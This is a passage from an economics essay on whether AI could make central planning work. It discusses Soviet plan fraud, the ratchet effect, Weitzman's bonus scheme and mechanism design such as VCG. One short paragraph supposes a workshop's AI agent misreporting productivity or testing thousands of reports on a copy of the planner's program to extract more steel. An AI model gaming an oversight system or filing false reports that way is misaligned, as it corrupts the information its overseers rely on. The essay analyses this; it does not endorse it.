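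The essay's better argument is that a system can't learn from what nobody recorded. Somebody decides to keep the transcript and the financial figures but not the handshake. The bank could install a camera, but somebody would first have to suspect that handshakes matter, and borrowers might behave differently in front of it.

### Rare and one-off facts

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Emanuele Martinelli, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. To find her the right one, Martinelli says, a planner would have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. No pattern in other people's data would reveal this.

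Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss a related difficulty, the "long tail" of situations that are individually rare but numerous in total. They cite evidence that language models struggle to learn rare facts and that people keep an advantage in diagnosing rare medical cases. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples. This is reasonable for rare diseases, since a thousand hospitals together see many more cases than one hospital does.

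Better learning does not help with Sarah's uncle, because the fact about him appears in no data. The planner has to ask Sarah, or let her choose the car. AI makes asking easier, since a language model could talk to millions of people about what they need, which no ministry of clerks could have done. But Sarah would have to realise that her uncle was worth mentioning. Similarly, the foreman whose press jams in damp weather may not think of it until the planner schedules that press for a wet week.

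Some facts also go out of date on the way to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Mars, where a rover has to act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. On Earth, delays of this kind matter mainly for very fast decisions, such as automated trading.

### Knowledge that comes only from trying

Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita went ahead over the objections of the rest of the company. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because its existence was part of what made people want it. A planner in 1978 with every survey in Japan would presumably have rejected it.

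But Sony was itself a hierarchy, and the decision came from near the top. The story is evidence that somebody needs the authority and the money to act against the forecast, but weaker evidence that this has to happen in a market. A market adds a large number of such people. Boettke, Candela and Truitt argue that this number matters because if fewer people decide how to use resources, fewer are in a position to recognise a problem or its solution. They add that private firms will have AI too, so a planner gains no advantage from it.

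An AI planner could run a million copies of a model to look for opportunities, but the copies would tend to overlook the same things, so it would have far fewer than a million independent judgements. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by Thinking Machines in July 2026, similarly criticizes the AI industry on the grounds that a model trained in one place gives everybody the same character, and it calls for many AIs that disagree and compete. Thinking Machines builds AI models for customers to adapt, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also concedes that AI can advance rapidly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. Neither condition holds for a new product, since the only conclusive test is whether people buy it.

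Martinelli goes further and holds that central planning is impossible whatever AI can do. A speed camera follows a fixed rule, and a chess program chooses its own moves towards a goal somebody gave it. Entrepreneurs set themselves new goals, and Martinelli finds no one with that role in the planned economies that Lange or Cottrell and Cockshott described. The argument also requires that AI systems can never set new goals of their own. Martinelli supports this premise only in a footnote, saying it is reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a planner needs either AI that can set goals or people with the freedom and resources to pursue their own.

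*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, raises a more practical difficulty. It argues that AI models compress data that markets produced, and that only competitive bidding reveals what people would have given up for the alternatives. This would be a serious problem for a planner that abolished markets but kept using a model trained on the old prices, because those prices would soon be out of date. It matters less for a planner that keeps consumer markets, as Lange proposed, although there would still be no competitive bidding for machines and materials. The preprint's analysis of 127 AI firms examines which of them survive and does not test planning.

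Boettke and Candela (2023) conclude that advances in computation cannot replace competitive discovery. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technological advances have important implications for whether planning is feasible. These positions are closer than they sound, because AI has made much existing knowledge transferable, which matters for planning, but trials are still necessary.

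### Why learn something the centre will copy?

The café manager wants to master the local cuisine because it makes the café more profitable and increases what she could earn on her own. Once the head office owns both the ovens and the knowledge, the second reason is gone. In their slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson use a simpler version of the model, with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and no coordination multiplier. In that version the entrepreneur always has less reason to invest under central ownership, and they warn of a "self-reinforcing cycle of centralization and reduced human capital".

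In the café model, a manager works harder under central ownership whenever λ is above 1 + 3α, which seems to avoid the problem. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count the results of her effort only when she is part of the group that is producing. In effect, they assume that AI can copy what she already knows, but that the head office needs her cooperation to use what she learns next. If its system could copy new knowledge as fast as she acquired it, the head office would no longer need her, and she would have no bargaining power and no financial reason to learn.

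In the steel example, B's better method raises the value of the best plan from 4,600 to 6,025, a gain of 1,425. Suppose B uses up time and steel worth 400 to find the method. The search is well worth it for the economy, but B will search only if it expects to keep more than 28 per cent of the gain. If the planner's sensors pick up every improvement at once and B keeps nothing, B doesn't search and the total stays at 4,600.

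Forbidding the planner to copy the method would also reduce the value of the best plan. If the method would also raise A's productivity by 30, to 110, the best plan with both workshops using it is worth 7,600. The planner therefore has good reason to spread the method, but there may be no method to spread if workshops expect to lose by this.

Some evidence suggests that people hold back from AI what they already know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in marketing, sales, human resources and management worked through a realistic task, such as negotiating a discount with a customer. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from their work. The participants were less likely to let an organisation's AI systems reuse this knowledge than to let human professionals do so, and those asked about AI expected to lose more influence and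 control. Among those who agreed to AI reuse, fewer released their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning. The support assistant learned its experts' skill from conversations, so a planner that relied on consent might miss some of the most useful material.

This small study of a simulated workplace measured willingness to share, not willingness to learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* comes a little closer, with a mathematical model of people who work in sequence. In the model, a higher chance of replacing one worker with AI gives that worker more reason to shirk and also weakens the incentives of those earlier in the sequence. But the model only covers effort on the job. It matters more to a planner whether people spend fewer years acquiring a skill when they expect AI to absorb it.

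The economy may lose little when fewer people acquire a skill that AI already has. The danger is losing knowledge that AI can get only through people, because it is rare or because conditions keep changing. Thinking Machines cites Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on its production line in 2014. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, explained that people need knowledge and skills of their own to teach the machine.

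A planner could try to keep people learning by paying them for what they find out, but it would have to identify whom to pay. Ekelhart and colleagues follow a support worker who corrects an unsuitable reply from an AI assistant. The correction goes into a log under the worker's name, then into a set of training examples, then into a new version of the assistant. By then, nobody can say with confidence how much of the assistant's behaviour came from that worker, and removing the contribution is harder still. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore propose recording the source of each contribution when it is made. The source of B's method would have to be recorded before any system learned from it.

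## Why people misreport to a planner

A planner that cannot see how productive a workshop is can ask its manager, but the manager may gain by lying. In the original steel example, workshop B has a productivity of 60 and should get 40 of the 100 tonnes. If its manager reports 80, the same as workshop A's productivity, the planner gives each workshop 50 tonnes. The extra steel is worth 150 to B, but A loses 250, so total value falls from 4,600 to 4,500.

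B could gain even more by reporting 100. It pays nothing for steel, so it wants more until the next tonne is worth nothing to it, which happens at 60 tonnes. This lie gains B 200 and costs the economy 400.

A can exaggerate too. If A reports 100 and B reports 80, the planner still allocates 60 and 40 tonnes, but it calculates a shadow price of 40 instead of 20. It would therefore spend up to 40 on producing another tonne that is worth only 20.

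### How Soviet managers met their targets

Soviet managers had reason to overstate what they needed and understate what they could produce. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites Joseph Berliner's research showing that a factory director whose monthly output fell one per cent short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary.

Supplies often failed to arrive, and a quota could rise without warning, so managers protected themselves with reserves, which they had to hide because the planners would have put them to use. Party investigators found a textile factory near Vladimir meeting its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and an Uzbek cotton farm overstating its yields by leaving some of its land out of the accounts.

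Ministries behaved similarly. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in Stalin's archives, describes ministries that proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning commission, while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises. They also held back information to protect themselves from interference, since almost any superior could change a plan at any time. One minister complained that it was better to have one plan "than to change it twenty times". An AI planner that recalculates its plan every night could give people the same reason to hold back information, unless it also made deliveries more reliable.

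The Hungarian economist János Kornai attributed excess demand for inputs to what he called the soft budget constraint. An enterprise that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to economise, so it asks for more materials than it needs, and shortages spread through the economy. B's free steel is an extreme case. Gregory and Harrison found that the archives largely support Kornai, since the state quickly abandoned its attempts to enforce budgets. But enterprises still cared about money, because subsidies took effort to get, and they pushed hard for higher prices.

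Many enterprises met their targets without producing what was needed. Most factories made too many different products for planners to set targets in tonnes, so planners set them in rubles, at fixed plan prices. *Prices, planners, and producers* explains that producers exploited this by inflating the plan prices of new products. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor-quality work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan in rubles. In Cheliabinsk in 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

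### Adding on

Some managers reported goods that did not exist, a practice known in Russian as *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Researchers who relied on émigrés and the Soviet press had concluded that small frauds were common and large ones rare. Harrison examined records of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 party investigations covering 1943 to 1962. Where the records gave the size of the fraud, it averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the investigations. Officials may have picked out the serious cases, so these figures probably overstate the typical fraud, but they show that large frauds did happen.

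On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 reported that it had completed its August plan, but it didn't complete it until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to produce. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment, and four days later a minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

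Comparing the seller's records with the buyer's can expose such frauds, but not if the two collude. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise that reports 100 tons of steel and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short and could complain, so the seller has to get the buyer to cooperate. Buyers often signed for goods they had not received, because they needed the seller's goodwill and feared worse treatment later. An AI planner could match every invoice in the economy and still miss a fraud if both parties had agreed on the false figure.

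Harrison thinks the evidence favours the theory that Soviet managers cheated more when plans were more ambitious. The party investigations show waves of fraud, with the highest peak in 1960. The economist Alec Nove had proposed in 1956 that cheating was roughly constant, which would at least have made the growth figures reliable. If Harrison is right, reports are least reliable when plans are most ambitious, and a planner can't correct for lying by assuming that everyone exaggerates by the same amount each year.

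The 1960 peak came during a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption. The party leader of Riazan province had made promises the province could not keep. Officials there and elsewhere slaughtered breeding stock, recorded future deliveries as already made, and sent the same meat through several provinces so that it would be counted more than once. The national leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had publicly endorsed the promises, so he too had an interest in good figures.

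Harsher punishment did not end the lying. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown on plan fraud, and the courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted and sentenced four of them to death. Within a year the prosecutions had almost stopped. Gregory and Harrison argue that punishment worked badly across the Soviet economy because officials could rarely tell who was shirking. Officials convicted many innocent people along with the guilty, so workers and managers covered for one another, which took effort away from production.

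### What the illegal deals revealed

Plans often left out supplies that an enterprise needed, so managers found them elsewhere. Many employed agents known as *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who used personal connections to get materials. These deals were part of what the economist Gregory Grossman called the second economy, meaning production and exchange for private gain or in knowing breach of the law. Ledeneva (2007), in *Blat, Kompromat and Siloviki*, argues that the Soviet system "was not a planned economy", because people had to get round its over-centralisation through informal exchange.

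The leadership partly accepted this. The minister of heavy industry told managers that he would not listen to excuses about missing materials, since a good manager "knows how to organize things". Gregory and Harrison conclude that the plan depended on loyal managers trading without authorisation, because planning mistakes made many orders impossible to carry out as written.

Each of these deals contained information about the plan's mistakes. When the planner keeps the old plan after B's productivity has risen to 90, both managers can gain by trading some of A's steel for, say, spare parts from B. Moving 15 tonnes of steel to B would recover all of the 225 that the old plan loses. A planner that noticed the deal would learn that its figure for B's productivity was wrong, but if it punished the managers, they would hide the next deal.

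But not every deal is evidence of a mistake. A's manager might have sold the steel for cash and kept the money. Soviet officials often could not tell such deals from those that served the plan, and corrupt managers always claimed to have acted for the plan. Even a deal that helped a factory meet its target could hurt others, since some factories got extra inputs by diverting goods meant for the shops. A private trade shows the two parties preferred it to the plan, which gives the planner a reason to investigate but does not prove the plan was wrong.

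### A bonus for telling the truth

In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus meant to reward honest reporting, which Weitzman describes in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). The enterprise chose its own target, and its bonus rose with the target at a rate b. Output above the target added to the bonus at a lower rate a, and any shortfall reduced it at a higher rate c, so that a < b < c. Soviet rules required a to be at least 30 per cent below b, and c at least 30 per cent above it.

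Take rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and an enterprise that knows it can produce 100.

| Target chosen | Bonus for the target | Adjustment | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | +4 for producing 20 more | 44 |
| 100 | 50 | none | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | −16 for producing 20 less | 44 |

The enterprise earns the most by reporting truthfully. If it sets its target too low, it earns only 0.2 instead of 0.5 on each unit above the target. If it sets its target too high, it earns 0.5 for promising each unit it fails to produce but then loses 0.8 for the shortfall.

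If an enterprise is unsure what it can produce, its best target is one it has a probability of (c − b)/(c − a) of reaching. With these rates the probability is a half. If the planner raises c to 1.1, enterprises choose safer targets and the probability rises to two-thirds. A planner could therefore raise c to get more cautious promises for materials that many other factories depend on. Weitzman also explains that planners kept targets, instead of simply paying for output, because other factories have to know in advance what they will receive, and unexpected extra output may be of little use.

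But he assumes the enterprise's inputs are fixed, whereas in the steel example a workshop's share of steel depends on its report. Suppose the bonus depends on the value B produces, with the same three rates, and the planner sets B's target from its reported productivity. With 100 tonnes to divide, B still does best by truthfully reporting 60, which earns it a bonus of 800. Reporting 80 earns only 575, because B falls far short of its target. With only 60 tonnes to divide, B gets 20 tonnes and a bonus of 500 if it reports truthfully. If it reports 70, it gets 25 tonnes and misses its target, but still earns about 519. When steel is scarce enough, the extra steel adds more to B's bonus than the missed target takes away. A later section covers payments designed for this problem.

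### When good results raise the next target

Weitzman called the Soviet scheme clever but warned that it left a second problem. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an "almost universal feature of economic planning". An enterprise that does well this year can expect a harder target next year, so it may do less than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

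In the full version of the Soviet scheme, planners first proposed a target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise then set its own target and earned b for every unit by which it exceeded the planners' target. Planners were supposed to fix their proposals for five years, which Weitzman thought would make the ratchet effect much weaker. But if an enterprise promises and delivers 10 extra units in the last year of one plan, the planners may respond by proposing 10 more for every year of the next, for the same bonus. The enterprise then earns 5 once and loses 5 a year for five years. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme did not work in practice for this reason.

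People misreport in market economies too. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that paying managers for meeting budget targets teaches them to lie when the company sets the budget, so the company loses the unbiased information it needs to coordinate its departments.

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, measured how much sales were reduced by ratcheting, or raising people's goals after they do well, at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set each salesperson's monthly goal as they saw fit, and some raised it much more than others after a good month. The company then moved everyone to one published formula. The researchers compared salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted to different degrees, and found that reducing ratcheting by one standard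 deviation raised sales by 19 per cent on average. Going from no ratcheting to some did about twice as much damage as going from an average amount to a lot, so a planner cannot avoid most of the loss by ratcheting only a little.

CCU's formula is close to what an AI planner might use. A salesperson's monthly goal is the sum of 25 per cent of sales one month earlier, 15 per cent of sales two months earlier, 10 per cent of sales three months earlier and 50 per cent of sales a year earlier. These weights add up to one, so selling an extra crate eventually adds a full crate to the salesperson's future goals. Under the formula, daily sales were 8 per cent lower once a salesperson had reached 80 per cent of the monthly goal, and 18 per cent lower just after the goal was met. Above 120 per cent of the goal, they were 27 per cent lower. Some of this slowdown may have occurred because commission stopped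 rising at 125 per cent of the goal, but a union document described the goals themselves as a "brake on sales".

In principle, a planner could promise never to use past results when setting targets. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting would raise CCU's sales by 34 to 39 per cent, but treat this as an upper bound because no company could make such a promise credible. An AI planner's promise might be more credible, since outsiders could check that its program ignores past results, although whoever controls the program could still change it. Keeping the promise would also do harm, because a planner that ignored what B had produced would go on giving B 40 tonnes after B's productivity had risen to 90.

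Competition for workers may be a better protection. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which the ratchet effect was substantial without labour-market competition and almost disappeared with it. A firm that punishes good work with harder targets may lose its best people to a rival. CCU faces little such competition, and a single planner for the whole economy would face none unless it let enterprises compete for staff.

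### Watching instead of asking

With better monitoring, an AI planner could rely less on reports, and many Soviet frauds would be much harder to commit. Cameras would have shown that the apartment blocks in Cheliabinsk had no roofs, and a tag on each carcass would have shown that the same meat was going round several provinces. Sensors could also have found the textile factory's extra machines.

Digital records would help less against people who hold back. CCU's salespeople entered their orders digitally, and the company knew what each of them sold every day. These records were accurate, but they didn't show how much more each person could have sold. Similarly, sensors in workshop B can record how fast a press runs, but not whether it could run faster. If B's manager runs it slowly while the planner is collecting data, the planner will underestimate B's productivity even though nobody has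 made a false report.

A planner can get around misreporting by comparing similar workplaces. If ninety-nine bakeries get more bread from the same flour and ovens than the hundredth, the planner can ask the hundredth why. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but struggled when technology was changing, because they lacked benchmarks for judging factories. AI makes comparisons easier, but it does not create a benchmark for the only factory using a new process. Workers can also distort a benchmark by all working slowly. One American worker told the researcher Stanley Mathewson in 1931 that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

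People also adapt their behavior to whatever the planner records. Frey gives the example of Chinese officials who are judged on patent counts and flood the registries with low-value filings. The patents exist, so checking that the count is accurate does not solve the problem. If CCU tracked visits to customers, its salespeople could make every visit without trying hard to sell anything. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but lists gaming of measures and getting people to report truthfully among the serious problems that remain.

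Distorted data can spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper point out that an AI planner can detect that something is wrong in a factory only if it knows what actually goes in and comes out. The planner's decisions also create new data. If a factory understates the speed of its press and the planner therefore sends it less steel, the factory will produce less, which will seem to confirm the low estimate.

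Stalin partly addressed misreporting by giving the job of telling the truth about the economy to Gosplan, whose leaders had less reason to lie because they were not responsible for results. An AI monitor with no bonus to lose would have the same advantage. But Gosplan depended on the ministries for its information, and in April 1933 it complained that their plans were too incomplete to use. An AI monitor would have the same weakness wherever the people it monitors control its information.

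The workshops may have AI systems of their own. If B's manager tells an AI agent to get as much steel as possible, the agent has the same incentive to report 80 as the manager did. If the planner's rules are public, the agent could also try thousands of reports on a copy of the planner's program and send whichever gets B the most steel. An agent that refused to lie would help only partly, because the manager could leave the spare press out of the agent's files.

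## Mechanisms that make truthful reports pay

An AI agent that tries thousands of reports on a copy of the planner's program will end up sending the true one if the true report earns its workshop the most. Economists have found payment rules that make the true report earn the most, and they have also proved that no rules can achieve some outcomes. Both kinds of result grew out of the calculation debate.

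### Hurwicz's question

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist from Moscow, went to Geneva to study with Mises and then to London to study with Hayek and Robbins, according to Boettke and colleagues. Myerson (2007) explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that economists could already show that free markets use resources efficiently under certain conditions. But this didn't prove that a command economy would do worse, because their price theory could not describe an institution that works without prices.

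Hurwicz began by asking how to reach a good decision when the information it depends on is spread among many people, which the economics site VoxEU (2007) describes as a planner's problem. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a set of rules that turns people's messages into an allocation and payments. The definition covers both markets, where the messages are offers to buy and sell, and planning boards, where they are production reports. With this definition, an economist can choose an outcome first and then ask whether any set of rules would produce it. *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015) calls this the engineering part of economic theory.

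In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of an incentive-compatible mechanism, one in which telling the truth is each participant's best choice. He also proved that in an economy where people trade goods they own, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always reach an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, all at once. This limit applies to markets as well as planners, since a trader with few rivals can get a better price by pretending to be less interested.

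### What the revelation principle means

There are endless possible mechanisms, so nobody could check them one by one. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, removes the need to. If everybody is doing the best they can under any set of rules, given what the others do, then some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcome by just asking people for their private information.

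In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes a price halfway between them. An owner with a value of $0 who admits it gets $10 if the buyer's value is $20 and $50 if it is $100, or $30 on average. If the owner claims $80 instead, there is no sale to a buyer with a value of $20, but a buyer with a value of $100 pays $90, so the owner gets $45 on average. In one stable result, the owner always claims $80, the buyer tells the truth, and they trade at $90 whenever the object is worth $100 to the buyer.

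A different mediator could get the same result by fixing the price at $90 and ignoring what the owner says, so the owner has no reason to lie. The general proof works the same way. The mediator asks for the truth, works out what lie each person would have told under the old rules, and acts on that lie. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because it already acts on the lie they would have chosen.

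The principle therefore implies that if no truthful mechanism can reach an outcome, no market, ministry or vote can reach it either, as long as people act in their own interest. It does not imply that everyone should report everything to a centre, and the truthful mechanism does no better than the one it imitates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that these question-and-answer mechanisms "are not intended as descriptions of real-world institutions". Economists use them to find the best possible outcome and then look for a practical institution, such as an auction, that delivers it.

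The principle also ignores the time and effort that communication takes, and it relies on a mediator whom everybody trusts and who hears each person in private. An owner who learned the buyer's answer first could gain more by lying. The principle does not rule out worse outcomes under the same rules, because honesty may be only one of several sensible ways for people to respond to one another.

### Charging each workshop for the other's loss

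The best-known incentive-compatible mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each participant pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

In the steel example, workshop A has a productivity of 80 and workshop B has 60. Without B, A would use 80 tonnes, worth 3,200 to it, and leave the other 20 unused. With B, A gets 60 tonnes, worth 3,000, so B pays the difference of 200. Without A, B would use 60 tonnes, worth 1,800 to it, but with A it gets 40 tonnes, worth 1,600, so A also pays 200.

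If A reports truthfully, B's report has these effects:

| B's report | Steel for B | Value to B | B's payment | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 1,350 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 60 (true) | 40 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 80 | 50 | 1,750 | 450 | 1,300 |

When steel was free, B gained 150 by reporting 80. Now B loses 100 by telling the same lie, and the economy loses the same amount. B's net gain always equals the total value of the plan minus the 3,200 that A could have got alone. B can't change the 3,200, so it profits most from the report that leads to the best plan. The same reasoning holds whatever A reports, so B doesn't need to guess whether A is honest.

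The mechanism also rewards truthful reports where the Soviet bonus failed to. With only 60 tonnes to divide, B nets 400 by telling the truth and 375 by reporting 70. When B's productivity rises to 90, it nets 2,600 if it doesn't tell the planner and 2,825 if it does, so it gains the whole 225 that the old plan was losing.

Charging the shadow price for every tonne would work less well here. With truthful reports the price is 20, so B pays 800 for its 40 tonnes and nets 800. If B reports 50, it gets five tonnes less, but the price of all its steel falls to 15 and it nets 962.50. Under VCG, B's first 20 tonnes are free because A would not have used them, and the charge per tonne then rises gradually to 20 for the fortieth. With thousands of workshops, one report would hardly move the shadow price, so charging it for every tonne would work almost as well as VCG.

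VCG assumes that a workshop cares about its payment. If the state covers the workshop's losses, as Kornai described, B can report 80 and have the ministry pay the 450.

### What to do with the money

The planner in this example collects 400, and it can't simply give the money back to the workshops. If it shares the total equally and B reports 80, each workshop pays 450 and gets 450 back, so steel is free again and B gains 150 by lying. The money has to go to somebody else or be wasted. A firm can put the money into other projects, but a planner for the whole economy has more trouble finding anybody whose reports did not affect the total.

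Payments can also fall short of a project's cost. The simplest version of the mechanism for shared projects charges each participant the cost of the project minus the total value the others report. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 50 to each of three towns. It is worth building because its total value is 150, but the other two towns' values always add up to 100, so each town pays nothing and the planner has to find the whole cost elsewhere.

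In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect the others to report, rather than their best choice whatever the others report. But some people would rather stay out of this mechanism, so it works only if taking part is compulsory.

A state planner has an advantage because it can compel people to take part. When a project needs everybody's agreement, people can hold out for a smaller share of the cost, and the chance of funding the project can fall towards zero as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this is one reason English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects required unanimity.

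### When the workshops agree on a lie

Each workshop does best by telling the truth if it acts alone, but both can gain by coordinating false reports. If A reports 60 instead of 80 and B reports 40 instead of 60, the planner still sends 60 tonnes to A and 40 to B. According to these reports, neither workshop could use more steel, so neither's share deprives the other of anything. Both payments therefore fall to zero, which saves each workshop 200. The planner also calculates a shadow price of zero and may stop producing steel that is worth 20 a tonne.

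B could break such a deal by reporting its true 60. It would then get 50 tonnes for a payment of 50 and net 1,700 instead of 1,600, at A's expense. But workshops that deal with each other every month can punish a partner who does this.

Bidders can sometimes keep prices low without making a deal. In certain auctions of divisible goods, each bidder can bid high for any quantity below its expected share. This makes it too expensive for the others to take more, so they all pay very little. The Academy cites the British electricity market as one that had this problem.

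### When nobody can pay

A planner choosing between a dam, a railway and a hospital may have to rely on people's rankings alone, because letting districts pay for influence would favour the rich ones. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options could win and people may rank them in any order, honesty is always everyone's best choice only under a dictatorship, where one person always gets their favourite.

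Suppose 40 districts put the dam first, 35 the railway and 25 the hospital, and the option with the most first choices wins. If the hospital's supporters prefer the railway to the dam, they do better by ranking the railway first, because it then beats the dam by 60 to 40. Other voting rules prevent this kind of misreporting but create other ways to gain by misreporting.

The theorem does not apply if people's preferences follow a simple enough pattern. For example, if the planner only has to decide how much to spend on a hospital, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, it can choose the median request and nobody gains by lying. But arguments about what an economy is for rarely reduce to a single number, so mechanisms help less with them than with allocating steel.

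### When the owner can refuse

In the steel example, the planner owned the steel. Now suppose A owns a spare press that B might want. Each values it somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Ideally, B would get the press whenever B values it more than A does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can always achieve this if both sides must be willing to take part and nobody else puts in money. No mechanism can do better than a double auction in which A and B each name a price and, if B's is higher, trade at the midpoint. If the press is worth w to A and v to B, then over most of the range A asks for 2w/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12. When w is 0.5 and v is 0.7, A asks for about 0.58 and B offers 0.55, so A keeps the press. They trade only if v is at least w + 1/4.

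This lowers the average gain to about 84 per cent of what it would be if they traded at every gap above 0. A gap of d in B's favour has density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from the smallest gap at which they trade up to 1. The integral is 1/6 starting from 0 and 9/64 starting from 1/4. Almost half of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

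With more traders the loss shrinks, and a double auction approaches full efficiency. The loss can also depend on who owns the object at the start. In Myerson's example with four possible values, the best mechanism misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. But if the person whose possible values are $20 and $100 had owned the object first, a fixed price of $50 would always have left it with whoever valued it more. A planner could therefore avoid some losses by first giving equipment to whoever is likely to value it most.

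### Would more computing power or better data help?

These limits come from what people are willing to reveal, not from slow computation. Myerson notes that linear programming can find the best mechanism for his example. A faster computer could do the same for much larger cases, but it could not improve on the best mechanism.

Better data can help by reducing the private information that causes the problem. If sensors showed exactly what the press was worth to A, the planner could offer it to B at that price, and B would accept whenever it valued the press more. The planner would need to know only one side's value. If its data only narrowed both values to between 0.4 and 0.6, the average loss would still fall from about 0.026 to 0.005.

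But workshops can distort sensor readings as well as reports. Data are also less useful for choosing between a dam and a hospital, because people's purchases reveal little about how they would rank the two.

A planner could instead try to remove the reason for lying. Myerson considers a manager who alone knows whether he is competent. If managers gain nothing from having their projects funded, an incompetent one has no reason to claim to be competent. A socialist state can arrange this more easily than private investors can, because investors compete to fund competent entrepreneurs and so leave them with profits that incompetent ones would lie to get.

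But a manager with nothing to gain also has no reason to work hard. Myerson describes a project that needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It has a one-half chance of success if the manager is diligent, but only a one-quarter chance if he diverts resources to himself, which is worth 30 to him. If he has no wealth of his own to put at risk, he stays diligent only if the state promises him at least 120 for success. That costs 60 on average, but the project's average surplus is only 20, so society loses 40 on average. Myerson infers that Soviet industrialisation may have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour.

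AI monitoring could ease this trade-off by reducing the amount the manager can divert. If that amount fell from 30 to 10, the necessary reward would fall to 40, and the project would break even.

### Using the answers against the people who gave them

So far the planner has kept to its own rules. Suppose instead that B truthfully reports the method that raises its productivity to 90, expecting to net 2,825, and the planner then copies the method to A. As before, this raises the value of the best plan to 7,600. But it also raises A's productivity to 110, so A alone could get 6,000 from the steel instead of 3,200. Under the VCG rule, B's payment doubles to about 1,200 and its net gain falls to 1,600. B would net 2,600 by staying quiet, so it does not report the method, and the economy gets 5,800 instead of 7,600.

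The argument for honesty depended on B being unable to affect what A could do alone, and copying the method breaks that condition. Copying adds 1,575 to the value of the plan, so the planner could promise to pay B the 1,225 it loses and still have 350 left. But once the planner has the method, it saves 1,225 by breaking the promise, and if B foresees this, B will keep the method to itself.

Informants will not tell a planner what they know if it will use the information against them. This is the planner's commitment problem, and the ratchet effect is a version of it that occurs over several years.

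Myerson's lecture includes a model of a ruler in a similar position. The ruler wants investors to bring in capital that he can tax, but he could also seize the capital and sell it abroad. Liberalising makes his promise not to seize it more credible, because people can overthrow him more easily if he breaks it. However, a false alarm may also bring him down. With Myerson's figures, an absolute ruler attracts no capital, while a ruler who accepts a 50 per cent chance of losing power if he seizes it attracts about 52 units, compared with an ideal of 88. But if the country has about twice the natural resources, the ruler prefers to keep his power safe and do without investors.

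Information is like the investors' capital in this respect, except that people can't take it back. By the same reasoning, a planner might get better reports if a court could penalise it for breaking its rules. Like the ruler with plentiful resources, a planner that could manage fairly well on its own data would have less reason to accept such a court.

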